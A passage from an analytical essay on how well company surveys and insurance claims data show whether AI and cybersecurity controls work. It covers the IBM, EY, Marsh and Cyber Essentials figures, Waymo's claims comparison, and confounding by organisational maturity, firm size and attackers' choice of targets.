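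IBM's dollar figures for individual cost factors also probably overlap. The 2025 edition lists 21 factors associated with cheaper breaches, including encryption, staff training and a board that oversees security, and puts a figure of about $111,000 to $227,000 on each. IBM looks at each factor in isolation, but the same companies probably have many of the 21, so each figure partly measures the other 20, along with organisational maturity. Adding the figures together would imply that a company with all 21 could cut the cost of a $4.4 million breach by $3.8 million, which IBM does not claim.

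### EY's survey of executives

The accounting and consulting firm EY asked about losses from AI more broadly. In the summer of 2025, it surveyed 975 senior executives anonymously online, according to an October press release (EY, 2025). All had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The results appear in EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* Ninety-nine per cent of the companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, $4.4 million on average. Companies that had defined principles for responsible AI had experienced 30 per cent fewer risks than those that had not.

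Other surveys differ widely on how common such trouble is. Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), based on about 1,500 executives, found that 95 per cent had seen at least one AI incident in two years, but put the average loss at about $800,000. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, as IT Brief UK reported, just over half of respondents said their organisation had experienced a negative consequence from AI in the past year. The surveys differ in their samples, the periods they cover and what they count. Two of the three most common risks in EY's survey were failure to comply with AI regulations and harm to sustainability goals, which few people would call accidents.

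Because 99 per cent of companies reported a loss, only about ten reported none, which is too few for EY to usefully compare companies that had losses with companies that did not. The 30 per cent refers to the number of kinds of risk and does not measure the money lost or the people affected. A company with one biased hiring tool that turned away thousands of applicants would therefore score better than a company with three trivial faults.

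The same executive reported both the principles and the risks. Someone who thinks well of the company's AI work, or wants it to look good, will tend to say that the company has clear principles and that little has gone wrong. This would produce a gap even if principles had no effect. If companies with principles monitor their systems more closely, detection bias would shrink the gap. EY's data cannot separate these biases from a real benefit.

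EY asked the executives it surveyed to match appropriate controls to five AI risks, and only 12 per cent got all five right. Chief risk officers did no better than average, at 11 per cent, while about a quarter of technology chiefs got all five. This is a strict test, since people who got each item right 65 per cent of the time, independently, would get all five right only 12 per cent of the time. EY also decided which answers were correct. Still, if executives do not know which control suits which risk, their answers about whether their company has suitable controls deserve some caution.

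EY then linked the controls to the losses. Companies that had lost more than $10 million reported an average of 4.5 out of 10 correct controls, and those that had lost $1 million or less reported 6.4. The order of events is unclear. The loss could explain the low score, because a big loss usually brings in investigators who find out which controls were missing, while a company without one may go on believing that its controls are fine. If companies had instead added controls after their losses, the gap would understate the benefit.

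EY's survey supports the statement in its press release that following responsible AI principles is "correlated" with good business performance, but not the causal claims based on it. A later heading in the release reads "Inadequate controls for AI risks lead to negative impacts", and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, wrote that good governance offers companies "a buffer against risks".

Asking the same questions for a second year might have shown whether the 30 per cent gap was stable, but the poll that EY (2026) released in March belongs to a different series, on technology companies. In that poll, 45 per cent of executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year, and 52 per cent of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval. The announcement gives the two figures side by side, but they do not show that the unapproved projects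 caused the leaks.

### Does it matter who pays?

IBM sells products that control access to data and AI systems, and its article on the 92 per cent figure ends with links to them. EY sells consulting and assurance services, and Infosys sells AI and consulting services. All three would benefit if readers concluded that they need more controls.

ComplexDiscovery rightly notes that IBM's commercial interest "does not make the data wrong". I see no sign that anyone invented numbers, and some of the published results are awkward for the sponsors. IBM sells AI, yet the 2025 edition of its report lists the adoption of AI tools among the factors associated with more expensive breaches. The report also includes a page of limitations, which states that the effect of the factors it left out is unknown.

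Sponsors' commercial interest is easier to see in how they explain their results. Infosys scored companies against its own standard for responsible AI and found that the "leaders" had 39 per cent lower incident costs per AI project. It writes that leaders "can expect" such savings, although only 25 of the roughly 1,500 companies qualified. In the same survey, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16 per cent higher losses than companies with smaller teams. Instead of blaming the large teams, Infosys suggested that these companies run more AI projects and detect more incidents.

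That explanation is sensible, and the report's numbers support it. Companies with the largest teams averaged 115 AI projects, against 93 for those with mid-sized teams and 75 for those with the smallest. They had 16 per cent higher losses but at least 24 per cent more projects, so their loss per project was at least 6 per cent lower. Large teams therefore look harmful if losses are counted per company but helpful if they are counted per project. But Infosys looked for alternative explanations only for the unwelcome result, and the ones it found apply just as well to the welcome one.

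Outsiders could check much of this if the sponsors released anonymised answers. For the 92 per cent figure, they would need only one table showing how many of the 126 organisations with an AI incident, and how many of the other 476, answered yes to the same question about access controls. The table would show how large the association is, though not whether it is causal. Ponemon's method is proprietary, so readers have to work backwards from rounded percentages.

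### Counting controls

Surveys are much better at showing how common controls are. They can measure how many companies limit access to their AI models, for example, which no laboratory test can do. The 2026 IBM edition reports that 32 per cent of organisations had an AI governance policy in place, 33 per cent were still writing one and 35 per cent had none. These figures are rough because of Ponemon's sample. Organisations with mature security programmes are probably over-represented, which would make policies look more common than they are, but the sample includes only organisations that had been breached, which may have the opposite effect.

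The wording of a question can change the answer more than the choice of sample does. In IBM's 2025 edition, 63 per cent of organisations lacked AI governance policies, but 87 per cent lacked governance "policies or processes to mitigate AI risk". EY (2025) found in the first wave of its survey that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. In the second wave, the average company had put in place seven of ten responsible-AI measures. Companies can hardly have changed that much over the one summer between the waves. The second-wave measures include stating principles and setting up committees, which are easier to put in place than working controls.

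A survey question about one specific control avoids most of this trouble, and the answer is useful once someone has measured the control's effect another way. Suppose a good trial found that access controls halve the risk of an AI incident. If 40 per cent of companies already have them, extending them to the rest would cut incidents by about 38 per cent, assuming the companies are otherwise alike. If 90 per cent already have them, extending them to the rest would cut incidents by only 9 per cent.

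## Insurance claims data

IBM interviewed only organisations that had suffered a breach. Insurers also keep records on customers that had no breach, so they can compare how often firms with and without a control suffer losses. The claims rate is the number of claims (policyholders' requests for payment) divided by the number of policyholders over the same period.

An insurance claim normally means somebody lost money. Much academic research on cybersecurity counts infected computers instead, but a security team may clean up an infection before it costs the firm anything (Woods and Seymour, 2024, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*).

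Insurers also lose money when they misjudge a risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that this gives insurers a direct reason to find out which practices work. Firms that audit AI systems have less at stake, because they do not pay when a client they approved has an accident. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents.

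An insurer needs to predict which firms will claim, but it doesn't need to know why. Suppose firms with multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) make fewer claims only because careful firms tend to install it. The insurer can still profit from offering those firms a discount, so the discount is not evidence that the login prevents anything.

### Losses that never become claims

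Claims data include only harm that somebody has insured against and asks an insurer to pay for. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the family may have no policy that covers the injury. If they never sue the developer, its liability insurer has no claim to record.

Most policies also have a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. Suppose it is $50,000, and a group of firms has ten incidents that cost $20,000 each and two that cost $500,000 each. A control that prevents the ten small incidents saves the firms $200,000, but the number of claims stays at two. If another control speeds up recovery and cuts a $60,000 loss to $40,000, there is one less claim even though the incident still happened.

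Some firms don't claim even when they could. Assured (2025) quotes British government research in which organisations typically felt that claiming wasn't worthwhile, partly because it might raise their premiums.

Claims data also leave out firms that insurers turn away, which can hide a control's benefit. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan said that insurers commonly require the main cybersecurity controls. Suppose firms with a required control make two claims per 100 firms. Firms without it would average four, but the insurer rejects the riskier half, which would make six, and accepts the other half, which makes two. Among all firms, those with the control would have half the claim rate of those without it, but the insurer's records would show no difference.

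### Eighteen studies of cybersecurity controls

In cybersecurity, insurers and brokers have begun to publish studies that link particular controls to claims, though these controls are for computer systems in general, not AI. Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academics. Each study had to cover real systems exposed to real attackers and measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. This excluded, for example, tests of whether antivirus software detects particular viruses. The studies contained 128 estimates but defined controls and outcomes too differently for an average to mean much, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

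Reducing the attack surface (everything an outsider could try to break into) came first. Firms do this through hardening, which means closing unused network connections and removing software they don't need. Installing security updates quickly came second. In the insurer Coalition's data, firms that ran software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

Woods and Seymour both held posts at Coalition, whose claims report is one of the 18 studies. Coalition scans its customers' systems from outside, so it has some interest in the finding that externally visible weaknesses predict claims. However, the highest-ranked measures are mostly routine work that a firm's own staff can do, not products it would have to buy, and Woods and Seymour say this makes them more confident in the result.

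A firm's attack surface depends partly on its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. In another study, revenue was the best predictor of insurance claims. Large firms tend to have more controls and more claims, so a comparison that ignores size can make useful controls look ineffective.

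Marsh McLennan's 2023 study is the one people quote most on individual controls. Marsh matched firms' answers to an insurance questionnaire with their later claims and calculated a ratio for each control:

ratio = P(claim | firm answered "no") / P(claim | firm answered "yes")

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Subtracting 1/ratio from 1 gives the percentage by which the claims rate was lower among firms that answered yes.

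| Control | Ratio | Lower claims rate among firms with the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Limits on administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 | 31% |

Marsh analyzed each control separately, so each ratio partly reflects a firm's other controls and its general management, as IBM's cost factors do. For example, firms with multi-factor login are also less likely to pay a ransom after an attack, which the login itself is unlikely to explain.

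On the questionnaire, firms answered a general question about whether they used "hardening techniques". I suspect some of the 5.58 comes from the wording of the question, because a firm that can confidently answer yes probably employs someone who knows what hardening is. Another firm also cannot learn from the answer which steps to take.

A large relative difference in claims rates can be a small difference in absolute risk. The insurer At-Bay reported claims rates of 0.19 per cent for firms that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers and 0.07 per cent for firms that used Google's email service. The first rate is 2.7 times the second, but the difference is only 12 claims per 10,000 firms. Even if the email system caused the whole difference, more than 800 firms would have to switch to prevent one claim.

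### Multi-factor login for an account and for a firm

Microsoft researchers studied accounts on the company's login service and found that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. In Marsh's data, firms that used multi-factor login had only 31 per cent fewer claims, the smallest reduction for any of the eleven controls tested.

Woods and Seymour suggest two explanations. One is uneven implementation, since a firm can truthfully answer yes if it protects only its administrators' accounts. Suppose a firm has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of falling to a password thief. Without multi-factor login, the firm is almost certain to lose at least one. If it protects every account and the risk for each falls by 99 per cent, its chance of losing at least one falls to about 10 per cent. If it misses 50 accounts, the chance is

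1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> × 0.9999<sup>950</sup> ≈ 0.45

So leaving one account in 20 unprotected raises the firm's risk from 10 to 45 per cent, even if thieves pick accounts at random. The risk is higher still if they look for the unprotected ones.

The other explanation is that the attackers differ. Google found that a login check on the user's device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, but only 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person. Marsh's clients may include many large firms that attract skilled attackers, some of whom can take over a victim's phone number and receive the login codes sent to it.

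The two studies also measure different things. Criminals can get into a firm without a password, for instance through an unpatched server. If only a third of claims began with a stolen login, multi-factor login that blocked all of those attacks would cut claims by a third, which is close to what Marsh found. Both percentages could therefore be right, although Microsoft was testing its own product and Marsh did not adjust for other differences between firms.

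AI safeguards raise the same problem. A content filter that stops 99 per cent of harmful requests protects a company much less when it covers only nine of the company's ten chatbots, especially if users learn which one has no filter.

### Marsh's second ranking

Marsh analysed claims again in 2025. The top control was endpoint detection and response, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack and helps contain it. Logging and monitoring came second, staff training third and incident planning fourth, according to Musselwhite (2025), in *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Hardening, which had led by a wide margin two years earlier, was not in the top four.

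Attackers may have changed their methods in those two years, or Marsh may have changed its questions or calculations. Either way, a buyer who spent most of a security budget on hardening because of the 5.58 figure would have relied on a ranking that did not last.

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that plan their response to incidents are less likely to make a breach-related claim. This surprised Marsh, because planning concerns what a firm does after a breach. A good plan could reduce claims by containing an incident before its cost passes the deductible. But we would also expect this result if rehearsals did nothing and well-run firms held more of them. The 13 per cent difference is small enough for either explanation to account for all of it.

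The result for endpoint detection is more informative because it compares levels of coverage, not just whether a firm had the control. Each extra 25 percentage points of coverage was associated with a 10 per cent lower chance of a breach, according to a summary by TechIntelPro. If the reductions compound, full coverage would be associated with a 34 per cent lower chance than no coverage. Confounding could also produce this pattern, but only if firms with 75 per cent coverage were better managed than firms with 50 per cent.

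Marsh drew a similar lesson about implementation, advising firms to ensure "comprehensive deployment and proper configuration" of controls (quoted in Beard, 2025, *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls*). Marsh was also more careful about causes in 2025 than in 2023. In its 2023 press release, it announced a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk, whereas in its 2025 report, as quoted by Insurance Portal, it said that basic practices "correlated highly" with fewer incidents.

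### The 92 per cent claim for Cyber Essentials

The British government has gone further and described claims data as proof. Its Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of control, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Organisations assess themselves for the ordinary certificate, while a higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

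In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech she gave as cyber security minister in October 2024, Clark said the government could "now prove" that the scheme works. Her main evidence was that organisations with the certificate were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. Other ministers have repeated the figure. Lloyd (2025), in *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, said the scheme had been "shown to reduce" the likelihood of a claim by 92 per cent.

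Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article for the National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the figure to the insurer that provides the free cover included with certification. IASME, which runs the scheme, says on its *Cyber Liability Insurance* page that British organisations with a turnover below £20 million get this cover when they certify the whole organisation. It pays out at most £25,000.

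Neither Clark nor Anne W says who the uncertified organisations were. Those organisations cannot have held the free policy, because only certified organisations get it. If the certified group consists of organisations with the free policy, the insurer compared customers on two different kinds of policy.

This comparison could easily exaggerate the benefit of certification. The free policy goes only to smaller organisations, while firms of any size can buy ordinary cyber insurance, and larger firms claim more often. If small firms made 2 claims per 1,000 and larger ones made 25, an insurer that compared certified small firms with uncertified larger ones would find 92 per cent fewer claims among the certified firms, even if certification had no effect.

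People who pay for a policy may also do so because they expect trouble, whereas certified firms get theirs free with certification. A certified firm that wants more than £25,000 of cover may buy a second policy elsewhere. If it then claims for an expensive attack only on that second policy, the insurer providing the free one may never find out about the attack.

The insurer may instead have compared certified and uncertified firms among its ordinary customers. That would remove the differences between policies but not those between the firms. To check the comparison, outsiders would need the number of policyholders and claims in each group, broken down by turnover and type of policy. The government could not supply these numbers. Narayan (2025), another minister, told Parliament in December that the government holds no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the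 past year, and then cited the 92 per cent. In an earlier answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government said it does not know how many payouts the free insurance makes.

I expect the scheme prevents some claims, because installing updates promptly and configuring systems carefully rank high in Woods and Seymour's review. But 92 per cent is more than Marsh found for any single control, even hardening, and firms can get the ordinary certificate by assessing themselves.

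The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* raises a weaker objection to the government's claim by contrasting the praise for the scheme with record numbers of cyberattacks. Most British organisations have no certificate, so attacks could reach a record even if certified organisations were very well protected.

Clark also cited an independent evaluation published that day. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. It found that 82 per cent of the scheme's users were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 85 per cent believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks, though both figures measure users' opinions. Users were also more worried about an attack, scoring 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for other organisations.

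Users of the certification scheme thought it very likely that they would have put the controls in place without the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting comments that such organisations may already be more inclined towards security, or may be overconfident. If the users are right, the controls could prevent many attacks while the scheme prevents few, because they would have had the controls anyway. A minister deciding whether to promote certification needs to know how much protection the scheme adds.

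The evaluation also cites earlier research in which the five controls dealt with 99 per cent of weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour describe a later paper on this work, in which researchers drew 200 known software weaknesses at random and checked them against the networks of four imaginary firms. Of the 137 that applied, the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent, assuming that the firms installed updates on time. In practice, firms often install updates late, and attackers don't choose weaknesses at random.

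### Few confirmed AI claims

There are hardly any AI-related insurance claims to analyse. Allianz Commercial (2026), the part of the German insurer that covers businesses, said in November that, based on current claims data, AI would not be among the insurance industry's 20 biggest causes of loss. Businesses, however, rank AI as their second-biggest risk. Allianz's *AI Risk*, published in July, describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

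Record-keeping is one reason it is hard to tell which insurance claims involve AI. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers have no system for tracking these claims, so they file them under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. If employees use AI tools without approval, even the policyholder may not know that AI was involved.

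Allianz now sorts AI losses into four kinds. Different people could have prevented each kind, so a single count of "AI claims" would be of little use for judging a safety control. The last column of this table is my own assessment.

| Kind of loss | Example | Who could have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system causes the harm | A truck's driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle in its blind spot | The system's maker, or the driver |
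| AI is a factor in a wider business problem | Shareholders sue over exaggerated statements about a company's AI | The company's directors |
| AI helps a criminal | Fake video of senior executives persuades an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer £20 million | The provider of the video tool, or the victim's payment checks |
| A firm depends on AI that stops working | An outage forces a retailer's warehouses to switch to paper | The retailer, with a better fallback |

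The Arup case shows how hard it can be to connect a claim to a control. To determine whether a content filter on the video tool would have stopped the fraud, the insurer would need to know which tool the criminals used and what filter it had, but the victim, who makes the claim, doesn't have this information.

No insurer appears to have published claims rates for policyholders with and without a particular AI control. Allianz Commercial reports lower breach costs at organisations that use AI to detect and prevent attacks, and IBM reports a similar finding, but both results concern cybersecurity tools that use AI rather than safety controls on AI.

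Even an insurer that recorded every control would need many customers. At-Bay's overall claims rate in the email study was 0.12 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect of a control that halved that rate, an insurer would need about 39,000 firms with the control and as many without it. AI systems also change quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so by the time enough claims had come in, the claims would involve agents that few firms still used.

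Policy wording hides more losses. Under silent AI cover, an existing policy neither names nor excludes losses from AI. Trout and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies in March 2026. This is exposure that insurers might have to pay for, not losses that have happened. The figure comes from another source and can only be a rough estimate, since Trout and colleagues also call the exposure "invisible". Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, mentions critics who note that AIUC would gain if more firms bought specialist AI insurance.

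Insurers have begun to end silent cover by excluding AI. A standard form introduced in January 2026 lets them exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions make claims even harder to interpret. If an insurer excludes AI losses in January and also asks customers to install monitoring, AI claims will fall by the same amount as they would have without the monitoring.

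Other insurers now name AI losses as covered, which should eventually produce clearer records. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that some insurers specialise in models whose accuracy declines over time, and others in false statements by chatbots or in deepfakes. The study relies on insurers' public statements, including marketing material, and does not measure which claims get paid. Much of this cover dates from 2025 or later, so few claims can have been processed. The firms that buy it may also be untypical, because those that expect losses have the most reason to buy it.

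For now, Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices partly by testing customers' AI systems and checking their safeguards. That may be the best insurers can do with so few claims. But a lower premium for a firm with a content filter would then reflect the same sort of laboratory test that developers already publish, so citing the discount as independent evidence that the filter works would count the same kind of evidence twice.

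Insurers can learn from even a small number of claims by studying each one closely. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists started the Closed Claims Project, which pooled confidential claims files to find out what had gone wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting advice got premium reductions of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues write that many people regard the project as a major reason.

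Other things in medicine also improved over those decades, so the fall in deaths cannot show how much the project contributed. The files were useful because doctors could learn from them how patients had been harmed and get ideas about what to change. An insurer could use 30 well-documented claims against AI agents in the same way. It might find, for example, that 20 of the agents had permission to delete data they never needed to touch.

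### Driving, where claims are plentiful

Claims are much more informative for driving. Most American drivers must carry liability insurance, crashes are hard to overlook, and people who get hurt have good reason to claim. Insurers also know roughly how far people drive, so they can calculate claims per mile. AI agents have no agreed measure of use equivalent to miles driven, although Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums should depend on how much a customer uses AI.

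Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers, has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. Their first study, in 2023, covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had no injury claims, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, there would be a less than 2 per cent chance of it having no claims. But the numbers were too small to show how much safer it was, and the true reduction could have been only about an eighth.

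A December 2024 update, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, covered 25.3 million miles. For comparison, Swiss Re drew on more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles of human driving.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

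Two injury claims is a small number, but 26 were expected, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about 72 to 99 per cent. Waymo employees helped write the study, but this matters less than if they had also decided what counted as an incident, because other road users decided whether to claim.

The reduction is 92 per cent, the same as for Cyber Essentials, but the evidence for it is much better. The researchers published the number of claims and the miles driven, said who was in the comparison group, and adjusted for where people drive. They also repeated the comparison with only newer human-driven cars, in case modern safety equipment explained the difference, and still found 90 per cent fewer injury claims. However, taxis are on the road at different times and for different reasons than private cars. The study also compares a complete automated driver with people, so it cannot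 show which of Waymo's safety controls matter.

Claims data did not show the benefit strongly expected of anti-lock brakes, a single control. The brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer, and on test tracks cars with them generally stopped in a shorter distance on wet roads. In the 1990s the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body that American insurers fund, compared claims for otherwise identical cars with and without the brakes. Much of the comparison was between successive model years, before and after the brakes became standard equipment, so careful drivers choosing safer brakes were unlikely to have skewed the results. The institute found no difference in how often owners claimed for collision damage or in how much the damage cost, even in northern states in winter.

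A longer 2009 study by Kahane and Dang for the US road safety regulator found that anti-lock brakes reduced non-fatal crashes by about 6 per cent for cars and had almost no net effect on fatal ones. So the brakes probably prevented some crashes, but far fewer than the track tests had led people to expect. Some drivers may have stopped the system from working properly by pumping the pedal, as they had learned to do with older brakes. Others may have driven faster because they felt safer. Test drivers also brake hard at a planned moment, whereas many drivers on the road brake too late or not at all, a problem that only automatic emergency braking later addressed.

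## Why well-run organisations make their controls look effective

Company surveys and insurance data mostly compare firms that chose a control with firms that did not. Well-run firms are more likely to adopt a control and also tend to have fewer incidents for other reasons, so the comparison can make a control look effective when it does nothing.

### A control that does nothing

Suppose that half of 1,000 firms using AI are well run. In a given year, 5 per cent of the well-run firms have an incident, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A vendor sells a monitoring tool that has no effect on incidents. Of the well-run firms, 80 per cent buy it, as do 20 per cent of the others.

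| | Firms with the tool | Their incidents | Firms without it | Their incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mature | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Other | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 40 (8%) | 500 | 85 (17%) |

A survey report would normally contain only the bottom row, in which 8 per cent of firms with the tool have incidents, compared with 17 per cent of firms without it. That is a reduction of 53 per cent, but the difference vanishes once we stratify by maturity, comparing mature firms with each other and the rest with each other. A larger sample would make the 53 per cent figure more precise, but it would still be misleading.

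So a useless tool can easily produce a figure as large as those in real studies. Marsh's reductions for staff training, email filtering and multi-factor login are all smaller than 53 per cent. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour describe a survey of Israeli firms in which using six easy controls together was associated with a fall in the share of firms attacked from 80 to 42 per cent, a relative reduction of 48 per cent. Firms that manage all six are presumably among the better-run ones.

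### Why login checks go with fewer ransom payments

Researchers can sometimes see signs of an organisation's maturity in their data. The cybersecurity company Arete investigates ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a firm's data and demand money to unlock it. Arete and the research firm Cyentia Institute found that 69 per cent of victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent without it. Cyentia Institute's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1*, which covers 1,288 investigations, reports that the gap appears even when multi-factor login protects only some of a firm's accounts.

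In these cases the criminals had already got in, and multi-factor login does nothing to restore encrypted files. It was still associated with a 12-point gap in how often firms paid. Backups can restore files, yet the same data show no statistical difference in payment between firms that had them and firms that did not. Firms that proved able to recover did pay less often, in 65 per cent of cases against 84. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with multi-factor login are more mature in general, and that their maturity helps them recover.

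Epidemiologists call an outcome that the intervention cannot affect a negative control outcome. If organisations that adopt a safety control do better on such an outcome, something other than the safety control explains the difference, and it may well explain part of the difference in incidents too.

A little of the 12-point gap in ransom payments might be a real effect of multi-factor login, because a login check on the backup system could stop criminals from deleting the backups. The gap may also vary between industries. In Arete and Cyentia Institute's *Financial Services Sector Spotlight*, 62.5 per cent of financial firms with multi-factor login paid, but the report gives two possible baselines, 63.6 and 70 per cent, and finance made up less than 5 per cent of the cases.

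The data end in May 2022, and the login check has probably become a poorer sign of maturity since then because nearly every firm now has it. In a survey by the security vendor Sophos (2026), victims had it in some form in 97 per cent of the ransomware incidents that began with stolen login details.

Researchers could use the same test on AI controls. Suppose companies with a content filter on their customer chatbot report 40 per cent fewer harmful answers than companies without one. A researcher could ask both groups how many laptops they lost last year. If the companies with filters lost 35 per cent fewer, the filter deserves little of the credit. Assuming that good management reduces both problems by the same proportion, the part left for the filter is

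1 − 0.60 / 0.65 ≈ 8 per cent

That assumption is doubtful for laptops and chatbots, so a more closely related outcome would be better. For instance, a filter that screens only questions about biology should not change how often the chatbot invents legal citations. Parents who switch on safety settings may also supervise their children more closely in other ways, so a researcher could check whether their children have fewer bicycle accidents.

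The incident record from before installation is the most widely available negative control, because a filter installed in March cannot have prevented an incident in January. If the firms that installed the filter already had fewer incidents than other firms the year before, their good record afterwards is weak evidence that it works. Finding no earlier difference is reassuring but not conclusive, because the sample may be too small to reveal one, or the firms may have begun to improve for other reasons just as they bought the filter.

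### Size and targeting

Maturity flatters controls, whereas a firm's size often hides their benefit.

*Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017) covers 1,259 web-hosting companies that keep many customers' websites on shared servers. Half of them hosted about 10,000 domains or fewer, and the largest hosted around 33 million. Size explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse. Adding four measures of security, built from 15 indicators, raised the share explained to 74 per cent for malware and 76 per cent for phishing.

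An effect can be large even if it accounts for only three to five points of the variation. When companies differ in size by a factor of thousands, size will account for most of the variation. For companies of equal size, the same model predicts that the best tenth on one measure, web application security, would have less than a quarter as many phishing incidents as the worst tenth.

Even that fourfold difference is not the effect of a control. The researchers first tried to link phishing to individual weaknesses, such as outdated versions of WordPress and similar programs for running a website. Hosts with more outdated installations had more phishing. But when the researchers also accounted for how many sites ran such programs at all, and how many hid the version number, hosts with more outdated installations had less phishing. Sites that use these programs attract attackers whatever the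 version, so the first calculation made missing updates look like the cause.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues therefore stopped treating single indicators as causes and used them together as signs of "security effort". They reason that a host that hides its version numbers probably takes other precautions that outsiders can't see. The fourfold difference they found is thus closer to a measure of organisational maturity than of any one precaution.

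Criminals' choice of targets can hide a control's benefit even after an analysis adjusts for firm size. Woods and Seymour note that financial firms suffer many incidents despite investing in the best controls, because criminals target them more. Suppose a control halves the risk for every firm that uses it. Of 200 banks, 180 have it, and it cuts their risk from 40 to 20 per cent. Of 1,800 other firms, only 180 have it, and it cuts their risk from 10 to 5 per cent. The firms with the control then have 45 incidents among 360 firms, or 12.5 per cent. The firms without it have 170 among 1,640, or 10.4 per cent, so the control appears to raise the risk by a fifth.

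AI developers differ in the same ways. A chatbot with 100 million users will produce more incidents than one with 100,000, so a fair comparison needs rates per user or per conversation. Even these rates don't correct for targeting. People who enjoy defeating safeguards probably prefer to target a famous model, which may also have the strongest safeguards.

### Matching, regression and firm fixed effects

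Researchers can adjust for such differences in several ways. In matching, they pair each firm that has the control with a similar firm that does not, and compare incidents within the pairs. When there are many characteristics to match on, researchers usually combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics adopts the control. In regression, they fit an equation that predicts incidents from the control and the other characteristics, and use it to estimate how incidents differ with the control when the other characteristics are held constant.

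Both methods assume that, among firms with the same recorded characteristics, adoption is unrelated to how many incidents a firm would have with the control and how many it would have without it. Nobody can test this fully, because one of the two numbers is always unknown for each firm. Matching also needs comparable firms with and without the control, so mature firms can't be matched if all of them have adopted it.

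Maturity is hard to measure, and adjusting for a poor measure of it removes surprisingly little of the bias. In the example of the 1,000 firms and the useless tool, a researcher might rate each firm's maturity with a questionnaire that puts one firm in five into the wrong half, with the same error rate for firms with and without the tool.

| | Incidents with the tool | Incidents without it | Apparent reduction |
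| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated mature | 20 of 340 (5.9%) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 53% |
| Rated not mature | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 65 of 340 (19.1%) | 35% |

The tool still appears to cut incidents by 42 per cent on average across the two halves. The researcher could truthfully write that the result holds "after adjusting for organisational maturity". This example assumes that the questionnaire classifies 80 per cent of firms correctly, which seems generous for a self-assessment.

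Firm fixed effects avoid the need to measure maturity. The researcher follows the same firms for several years and compares each with itself, using an equation such as

Y<sub>it</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> + βD<sub>it</sub> + e<sub>it</sub>

Y<sub>it</sub> is the number of incidents at firm i in year t, and D<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the firm has the control that year and 0 if not. a<sub>i</sub> accounts for everything about the firm that stays constant, including how well it was run at the start. b<sub>t</sub> accounts for whatever changes for all firms in a given year, such as a new type of attack, and e<sub>it</sub> is chance variation. β is the estimated effect of the control.

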